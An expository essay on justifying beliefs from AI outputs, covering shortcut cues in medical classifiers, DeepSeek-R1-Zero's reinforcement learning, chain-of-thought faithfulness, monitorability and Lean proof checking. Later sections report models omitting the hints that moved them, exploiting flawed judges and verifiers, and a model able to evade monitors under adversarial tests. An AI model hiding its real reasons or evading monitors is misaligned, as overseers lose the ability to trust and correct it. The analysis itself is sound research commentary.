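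Ruling out cues one at a time does not rule out that a network uses several together. In the cat example, no single pixel was much better than a coin toss, but together the pixels were right 97.7% of the time. Some cues may also be artefacts of how the images were made. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays and Mitigating These Factors Reduces Underdiagnosis Bias*, found that the settings used to take and process an X-ray affect predictions of race. If hospitals record images of different groups under different conditions, a network can learn to predict race from those conditions rather than from anything in the patients' chests. The danger is that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut, and a doctor looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

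The retinal evidence was easier to uncover. In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs and used software to highlight the parts of each image that influenced the network's prediction. From these highlighted images, they wrote 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine of the differences appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in another set.

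The five surviving hypotheses are that male retinas have a greater total length of blood vessels than female retinas, more vessel branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling male from female retinas. After the lesson, they improved substantially. So people could state and use the features. They could also endorse them to a fair extent, because the two rounds of testing compared the features with patients' actual sex, which did not require trusting the network. The ophthalmologists were given the evidence in words, whereas the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves alone.

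These tests established facts about eyes, but they did not show how the network works. It may also use other cues, or use the five in ways that nobody has described, so the doctors' success does not show that people could follow the network's whole standard.

### A classifier that works in one hospital and fails in the next

If nobody had managed to describe the retinal evidence, would a doctor who accepted the network's classifications still have justified beliefs? Philosophers disagree about cases like this, and a simpler example helps to show where they differ.

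A classifier checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Hospital A has 1,000 patients, 500 of them with pneumonia. Staff X-ray the sickest patients at the bedside with a portable machine. These patients include 450 of those with pneumonia and 50 of those without. The portable machine leaves a faint grain in the image. Nobody knows that the classifier reports pneumonia whenever it detects this grain. It correctly classifies 450 patients with pneumonia and 450 without, so it is 90% accurate.

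Hospital B also has 1,000 patients, 500 of them with pneumonia, but it X-rays everybody on the same fixed machine. The classifier finds no grain, so it classifies every patient as free of pneumonia, missing all 500 cases and scoring 50% accuracy.

The example is invented, but real classifiers have the same problem. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) tested a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from.

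### Reliability without reasons

*Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if a dependable process produced it, whether or not anybody can follow the process. Most of us recognise faces without knowing how we do it, yet we seem justified in believing that a friend has walked in. By this account, a doctor who accepts the classifier's classifications has justified beliefs in hospital A but not in hospital B, where the classifier is no more accurate than a coin toss, even if both doctors have read the same brochure and feel equally confident.

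The classifier is 90% accurate at hospital A, 50% at hospital B and 70% across the two. All three figures are correct, but each describes a different process, and reliabilism by itself does not determine which figure matters for the next patient. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. A doctor at a third hospital faces it because she has to decide whether her hospital resembles A or B without knowing what the classifier detects.

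In *Grounds for Trust: Essential Epistemic Opacity and Computational Reliabilism*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a version of the view for computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. According to *computational reliabilism*, people may trust the results if there are good grounds for thinking the program reliable. These grounds include checks of the program against its specification and against observations, tests of whether its results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

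In hospital A, a good track record would support the classifier. A robustness test would not, if it included X-raying the same patients on both machines, because the classifier's verdicts would change with the machine. So people can use computational reliabilism to find the fault without examining the network's internal workings, but only if they test the right thing. They are more likely to do that if they have some idea of what the classifier might be using.

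### The testimony gap

Philosophers who follow Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom start from what people do when they claim to know something. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in a "logical space of reasons", where one has to justify what one says, rather than describing it. Brandom adds that an assertion is an action that brings commitments. Someone who says that a coin is wholly copper commits to defending the claim, accepting that the coin conducts electricity, and denying that it is wholly aluminium. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave hasn't really made the claim.

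Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply this to machines:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it.
2. Only something that we can hold responsible can do that.
3. We can't hold machines responsible for what they do.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. So a machine's output is no reason to believe anything unless a person takes responsibility for it.

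To support the third step, they argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine the person feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that a machine has no face or body in which we could recognise either. They say readers may prefer other grounds for this step, since the rest of the argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not responsible.

The last step is the weakest. A thermometer can't take responsibility for anything either, but its reading is a good reason to believe that the room is cold, because a reading can be evidence without being testimony. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that somebody checked the thermometer and stands behind it, which is often true. But a doctor who finds an unlabelled thermometer and sees that it agrees with ten others has a reason to trust it, even if nobody has vouched for it. Taking responsibility for a bad instrument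 also doesn't make it more accurate. If a doctor in hospital B signs all the classifier's reports and sincerely accepts the blame for errors, the classifier still misses all 500 cases.

Still, their argument identifies something that reliabilism leaves out. Suppose the classifier in hospital A is 90% accurate, but nobody has measured its accuracy, and a doctor believes its results anyway. A reliabilist would say that her beliefs are justified, but a follower of Brandom would disagree because she has no answer when a colleague asks how she knows. If somebody does measure the accuracy, the doctor can reply that the classifier was right about 900 of the last 1,000 patients, and much of the disagreement disappears.

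The colleague might next ask whether those patients were like the one in front of them. The doctor in A can say yes, but the doctor in B has no good answer, and looking for one would lead her to test the classifier on her own patients. So dependability makes the classifier worth believing, but people find out where it is dependable by asking for reasons.

*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues that complexity does not disqualify an AI system from being a rational agent, and that a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them. The pneumonia classifier fails this test because it outputs only a label.

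A system that could also talk would do better, but its explanations could be misleading. Asked why it reported pneumonia, it might mention a shadow in the left lung, which could be a good medical reason even if the verdict depended only on the image's grain. A better test would be to ask the system whether its verdict would stay the same if the patient had used the other machine, and then check its answer. A system that answered such questions accurately and withdrew claims it could not defend would be taking part in giving reasons, at least in a practical sense. Sparrow and Flenady would say that it still could not be responsible for its claims.

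### Justifiable without being explainable

Another proposal is to ask whether using the system is defensible instead of asking for explanations. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the action. They think an explanation has to give motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. Similarly, an American appeals court asks whether the lower court's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge.

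Babic and colleagues are sceptical of software meant to explain individual decisions. One popular method fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour near a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, the formula might show that he would have got it with a higher income. But the formula for another applicant would be different, just as a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. They call the result a rationalisation.

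They also argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. A simple formula for allocating donor organs could be fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this formula, and would therefore see that they shouldn't trust it. In their view, people can trust a system that is reliable and whose expected benefits and harms have an acceptable ethical justification.

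This clearly rules out using the classifier at hospital B, where it isn't reliable and no distribution of benefits could justify it. Hospital A is a harder case. The classifier misses 50 cases of pneumonia there, all among patients well enough to use the fixed machine, and raises 50 false alarms among the sickest patients without pneumonia. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the hospital does for these patients, an ethical question that can't be settled with a diagram of the network. In this respect Babic and colleagues are right that explanation is not enough.

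The comparison with paracetamol, however, makes the classifier look more reliable than it is. The drug works by much the same chemistry in every hospital, while the link between the grain and pneumonia depends on how staff at hospital A assign patients to machines. If the hospital replaced its portable machines with ones that leave no grain, the classifier's accuracy would immediately fall to 50%. Anyone who knew about the grain could predict this failure, but doctors who knew only the classifier's track record could not.

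## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned from checked answers

Unlike the pneumonia classifier, many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like a justification, and people can read it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had learned to write very long chains of thought through training that included no worked solutions and rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

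### What the developers supplied

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, mostly from the web. Developers usually then train such a model on worked solutions. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They went straight to reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

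The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice about how to reason. A program then awarded points for two things, with equal weight:

- *Accuracy*: the final answer matches the reference answer or, for programming problems, the code passes a set of tests.
- *Format*: the reasoning is between the right markers.

This score did not depend on the content of the reasoning. According to a longer preprint by the same team, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check for correctness. They also avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had seen models exploit flaws in such judges during long training runs.

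People therefore set the standard for accepting a final answer and left the model to learn which steps were worth writing before that answer.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The training method is called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the method compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − the group's mean) / (the group's standard deviation)

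Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so that only accuracy matters, and 4 of them are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The scores for other groups are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Score for a correct answer | Score for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
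| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare correct answer to a hard question has a large effect on training, as does a rare wrong answer to an easy one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because every answer earns the same reward.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. It gives every token in an answer the same score. If a chain of thought contains a false step but ends in the right number, the false step gets as much credit as the sound ones. The method relies on averages to correct this, since false steps should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

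The algorithm keeps training stable by limiting how much any one update can change the model and by applying a small penalty if the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions.

### Higher scores and longer reasoning

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over many attempts. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors. On the hardest problems in MATH, another collection of competition questions, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

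The chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Halfway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The team counted ten words associated with this kind of behaviour, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", which became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

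These counts are suggestive but have two weaknesses. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in length and accuracy to this change, so the team may have helped cause the surge in "wait". Longer answers also contain more of every word, so if the counts are totals rather than rates, the growth in length could explain much of the increase.

### Language mixing and what it cost to remove it

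R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Its base model had trained mostly on those two languages, and the reward was the same whichever one it used.

The developers added a bonus when training R1, the model they meant to release. The bonus equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. For an English question, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 points. A correct answer earns 1 point for accuracy, so it always scores at least as high as a wrong one, whatever language its chain of thought is in. Among correct answers, those with a larger share of the chain of thought in the target language score higher.

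The team tested the bonus separately on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Without the bonus, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The bonus kept the mixing under control, with about the same accuracy in mathematics and slightly lower accuracy in programming. So language mixing does not seem to have helped with mathematics. It may have helped a little with programming, or accuracy there may have dropped only because the model now had a second goal to pursue.

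The developers did more than reward a consistent language. They had R1-Zero write chains of thought, kept the correct and readable ones, and asked human annotators to rewrite them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team then trained the base model on these examples before any reinforcement learning. These are the scores of R1-Zero, an early version of R1 and the finished R1, in per cent:

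| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The developers attribute the early version's weaker reasoning to the small number of rewritten examples. The finished model, R1, caught up with R1-Zero on AIME but still scored lower on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA. Making R1's reasoning readable may partly explain the lower scores, but we can't tell from these figures, because the team also trained R1 on writing, general questions and human preferences.

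*DeepSeek-R1* warns that the first-person style of R1's reasoning reflects its developers' choices rather than human-like intelligence, and that this style may lead users to trust the model too much. It also says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think of.

### How much was learned from scratch?

Unlike AlphaZero's network, which started with random weights, R1-Zero's had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. The reinforcement learning included no worked solutions, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the earlier text exposed the base model to many examples of reasoning. Some of that text came from web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have learned indirectly from those models.

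Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran the base model on 500 questions from MATH and found that it already rechecked its work sometimes. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looked for this ability earlier, in models that were still being trained to predict text. When the researchers gave a model its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait,", it could detect that the reasoning was wrong.

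Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the rechecking and the extra length help. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes rechecked itself, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without rechecking. In nearly half the cases, rechecking did not go with higher accuracy. This is limited evidence against rechecking, because the model might recheck mainly when its answer is already likely to be wrong.

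They attribute the extra length to a detail of GRPO, which usually divides an answer's score by its length. A wrong answer with a score of −0.58 loses 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. But the same division favours short correct answers, so it can't directly explain why R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model. Some of that increase must come from R1-Zero solving harder questions, which need longer answers.

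*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of where the rechecking comes from, traces the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still almost never wrote it. One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The starting score is low partly because the prompt format didn't suit the base model.) Other phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait".

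The researchers could also see where the word came from in OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released copies from each stage of training:

| Stage of OLMo-3's training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After the main pretraining | 0.04 |
| After a second stage that included reasoning examples | 4.0 |
| At the start of reinforcement learning | 4.9 |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 12.4 |

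So reinforcement learning can make an inherited behavior more common but rarely creates a new one. Kou and colleagues counted words, though, and a model can recheck a step without using those words. Their models also had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion.

Other researchers attribute more of the self-checking to reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another large training run, describes little checking at first, then steadily more self-correction and backtracking as the model adapted to the reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tried to go beyond counting words by using GPT-4o to look for behaviours such as *backtracking* (noticing an error and changing the method) and *verification* (checking intermediate results).

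Such judgements need checking too. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the weighted share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The share also rose when one language model was the judge, but it fell from 26.0% to 12.9% when another was. On the experts' labels, the rise that *SRPO* describes also occurred in OLMo-3, but the model already revised some earlier steps before reinforcement learning.

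A larger dispute is whether this kind of training teaches new reasoning at all. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that it may mostly change how often a model uses paths of reasoning that the base model already contains. But for standards of evidence, how often and when a model uses a check matters a great deal. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error planted in the last step, and recording how often "wait" followed within two sentences:

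| | After an error | After a correct step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 |

The ratio is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, with "wait" as the observation and "this step is wrong" as the hypothesis. If one step in ten is wrong, seeing "wait" raises the probability of an error to 21% before reinforcement learning and to 24% after it. The bigger change is that the model now catches far more of the planted errors, though it also raises a few more false alarms. Rudner would see this as a change in how the model weighs missed errors against false alarms. At this stage nobody gave it examples of when to doubt a step, so in this narrow sense it learned part of its standard by itself, but people had taught it the vocabulary.

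### Models trained on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

If a chain of thought is the model's justification, it should be a good argument for the answer, and the answer should depend on that argument. Either can be true without the other. A lawyer may write an excellent argument for a conclusion she reached on a hunch. A student may reach the right answer through a chain of errors that happen to cancel out.

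*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) tested how much the quality of the argument matters. The study trained transformers from scratch on problems paired with a record of the steps a conventional program took to solve them. Every step in such a record has a definite meaning, so another program can check whether a model's own steps are valid. The study also trained models on corrupted records, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied. These models solved about as many problems as the ones trained on correct steps, and did better on problems unlike those in training. Further training with GRPO made the models' solutions more accurate but their steps no more valid.

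*Position* (2025), which argues against treating this kind of text as thinking, describes a similar experiment with question answering. The researchers broke questions into smaller parts that they could check, then built two training sets with correct final answers, one with correct intermediate steps and the other with incorrect ones. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. The kind of reasoning that users found easiest to follow did not produce comparable accuracy. *Position* also cites Dualformer, a model whose accuracy improved when its developers randomly deleted steps from the search records it trained on.

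One possible explanation is that extra tokens let a model do more computation regardless of their content. A transformer does a fixed amount of work per token, so a thousand tokens of filler still let it do more work before it answers.

These experiments show that a model can give good answers without valid steps, but valid steps may still help a model that writes them. A model trained on irrelevant text has to learn to ignore the text or find some other use for it. R1-Zero started with text that made sense, so it could have learned to rely on what the text meant.

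*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) addresses that possibility more directly. The study trained models with rewards for correct answers on a range of tasks, with and without chains of thought, and tested whether this made the reasoning easier to check and the answers more dependent on that reasoning. It concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to ensure either.

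### Whether models mention the cues that moved them

Researchers can also change something in the question and see whether the chain of thought mentions the change. For example, they might add a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. Suppose a model chooses C on 10 questions out of 100 without the note and on 60 with it. The note must have changed about 50 of its answers. If only 15 of those 50 chains of thought mention the professor, a reader of the other 35 (70%) would see an argument for C that leaves out the reason the model chose it.

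These numbers are invented, but *TRACE* reports that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning usually leave the hints they exploit out of their chains of thought. In the terms of Babic and colleagues, such a chain of thought may give normative reasons, but it omits the motivating one. A pneumonia classifier that explained itself in words could mislead a doctor in the same way.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If a model writes a complete and valid solution to an algebra problem, a reader who checks each step is justified in believing the answer, even if the model got it from a hint. If the model recommends a treatment, the reader usually can't confirm every step, and a hidden influence could be the most important thing to know.

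### Why rewarding answers does not keep reasoning readable

A chain of thought can become unreadable without anyone intending it. Suppose R1-Zero gives 16 answers to a question, 8 in ordinary sentences and 8 in a private shorthand. If 4 of each are correct, both styles have an average score of zero, and training makes neither more common. If 5 of the shorthand answers and 4 of the ordinary ones are correct, the formula for A gives the shorthand an average score of +0.13 and the ordinary sentences −0.13. Training then makes the shorthand more common, because the reward includes no penalty for text that people can't read.

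Several models' reasoning has drifted in ways that fit this. R1's developers found some of an intermediate version's reasoning "chaotic and difficult to read", and removed chains with mixed languages or very long paragraphs before training on the rest. Kou and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 model developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent during reinforcement learning. In their own study, OLMo-3 began to write "Wait, wait" more often, and one solution contained "wait" 36 times.

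Reinforcement learning can also remove a verbal habit. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 solutions in which sentences began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word still disappeared when the model was allowed longer answers. Answers improved both with the repeated "wait" in OLMo-3 and with its disappearance here, so we shouldn't assume that every odd feature of a chain of thought is useful. The language bonus supports the same point, since removing the mixture of languages made little difference to mathematics.

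Some things do favour readable reasoning. A language model starts out by imitating human text, so ordinary sentences are far more likely than any private code when reinforcement learning begins. The model also has to use what it has written, and it learned to do that from human text. The penalty for drifting from a reference copy helps too, but R1-Zero's developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting how far it can eventually go.

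Developers can also reward readability directly, as DeepSeek did, or train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. But rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to write presentable text while its answers depend on something else.

### How much developers can still learn from chains of thought

Developers read chains of thought, often with the help of other models, to catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. How useful the text is for this purpose is called its *monitorability*. In a mid-2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

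In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its evaluations had found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to try to do so. The company found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research.

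These results concern what a monitor can detect, which is different from whether the text is readable, because a chain of thought in clear English can still leave out most of the work that led to the answer. A model's design can make this more likely. Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all. People could still check such a model's solution to an algebra problem, but they could no longer look in its chain of thought for the reason behind a medical recommendation.

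## Proofs and solutions written for a checker

A reader who checks a model's algebra line by line doesn't need to know how the model found the answer. But readers get tired and miss mistakes, and a model that earns a reward whenever somebody accepts its solution may learn to produce the mistakes they miss. So the value of checking depends on the checker, or *verifier*. Computer scientists describe a good one by two properties:

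- *Completeness*: every correct answer comes with an argument that the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: the verifier accepts no argument for a wrong answer.

It is easy to achieve one of these by giving up the other, as with the two kinds of error in a drug trial. But a useless drug passes its trial by luck, whereas a model can search for an argument that will pass. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a random 1% of bad arguments. If a model tries 100 bad arguments for the same wrong answer, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Training against a verifier works like a search because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

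An argument that passes the verifier may still be wrong, or it may be right but nobody understands it. How often either happens depends on whether the verifier is a fixed program, a trained network or a person.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. It treats each statement as a type, which in programming means a kind of data, and a proof of the statement as an item of that type. An item of type "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. An item of type "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A procedure that takes such a pair and returns its first element therefore proves "if A and B, then A". Lean checks this proof much as other programming languages check that a program doesn't use a word where it needs a number.

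Long proofs in this form would be too tedious to write by hand, so a mathematician or a language model writes short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean's software expands these into a complete proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it against the rules of Lean's logic. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, nobody has to trust the software that builds the proof, because the kernel will reject an invalid one. The same applies to a language model that writes proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with millions for the software and the mathematical library around it.

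This design leaves only one small program, the kernel, that has to be correct. A mistake in the kernel that lets through a proof of a false statement is called a *soundness bug*. One such bug would be enough to make any statement provable, since, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes, every statement follows from a contradiction. According to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025), nobody has fully certified a kernel for a logic of Lean's kind, despite 30 years of attempts.

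Lean's practical record is reassuring. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole release history. Lean 4 has new features that the earlier proof of Lean's consistency doesn't directly cover, so the paper presents a second checker that can recheck the entire mathematical library. It would be surprising if both checkers had the same bug, but it's possible, since several separately built Go programs had the same weakness with surrounded rings.

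Lean is therefore about as close to sound as any verifier in use, but it is not complete. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind fails to prove some true statements about whole numbers. A more common problem in practice is that even when every expert would accept a proof, Lean can't check it until someone fills in the skipped steps.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

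The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what its author intended. For example, mathematicians suspect that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. That is, for every number N there is a number p such that p is larger than N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime. If someone translating this into Lean types "or" instead of "and", then p = 3 works for every N, because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean will then certify a very short proof of what looks like a famous open problem.

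According to Lean's manual, a check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement means what it was intended to mean. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. The main attraction of the method is that this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how useful a sound verifier is for training and where people are still needed. It works much like AlphaZero, with Lean's logic in place of the rules of chess, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. DeepMind trained it on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on the altered problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a mistranslation would have meant answering the wrong question, so people translated those problems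 by hand. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

AlphaProof had learned from human text and from human proofs in Lean before this training, so it started with more human knowledge than AlphaZero did. It then learned for itself which steps were worth trying. The standard for accepting a proof came from people, and training could not change it.

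### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

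If one of these results has a Lean version, a reader who has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem can accept the theorem without following the proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

For the others, readers have only the manuscript, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts after someone identified a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had noted that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing several hundred manuscripts at once would take experts a long time.

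In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too and would emphasise the wrong things, which warned readers that the argument might be bad. He says AI "has broken that signal" because its arguments always look convincing. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues treat formal proofs as a remedy for AI's unreliability and test the approach on open problems.

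A Lean certificate also doesn't show where a result came from or how much help the model had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that its model had found and formalised. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every October manuscript from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

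### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Even with the right statement, the proof that Lean checked may not be the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. This can't be right, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the true value is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

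The same thing can happen whenever a model has to keep revising a Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The kernel accepts any valid proof, whether or not it follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company said it had proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a certain function and its first m derivatives, using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean versions need m + 5. For a ripple in which each derivative is ten times as large as the one before, the extra derivative makes the limit about ten times looser, if we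 ignore the constants. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method.

The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So the theorem appears to hold, but a mathematician who uses the lemma from the written paper is relying on something Lean has not checked.

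The paper also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can do this for every case. People can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version, as the researchers did, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and they could not learn that from the computation. He thought their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. In his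 view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and proving theorems is only part of that.

As a young man, Thurston proved many theorems about *foliations*, a way of dividing a space into layers. His papers were correct but hard for outsiders to follow, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. Some advised their students to avoid it because they thought Thurston would soon leave nothing to solve. But he thought many interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and more people joined in.

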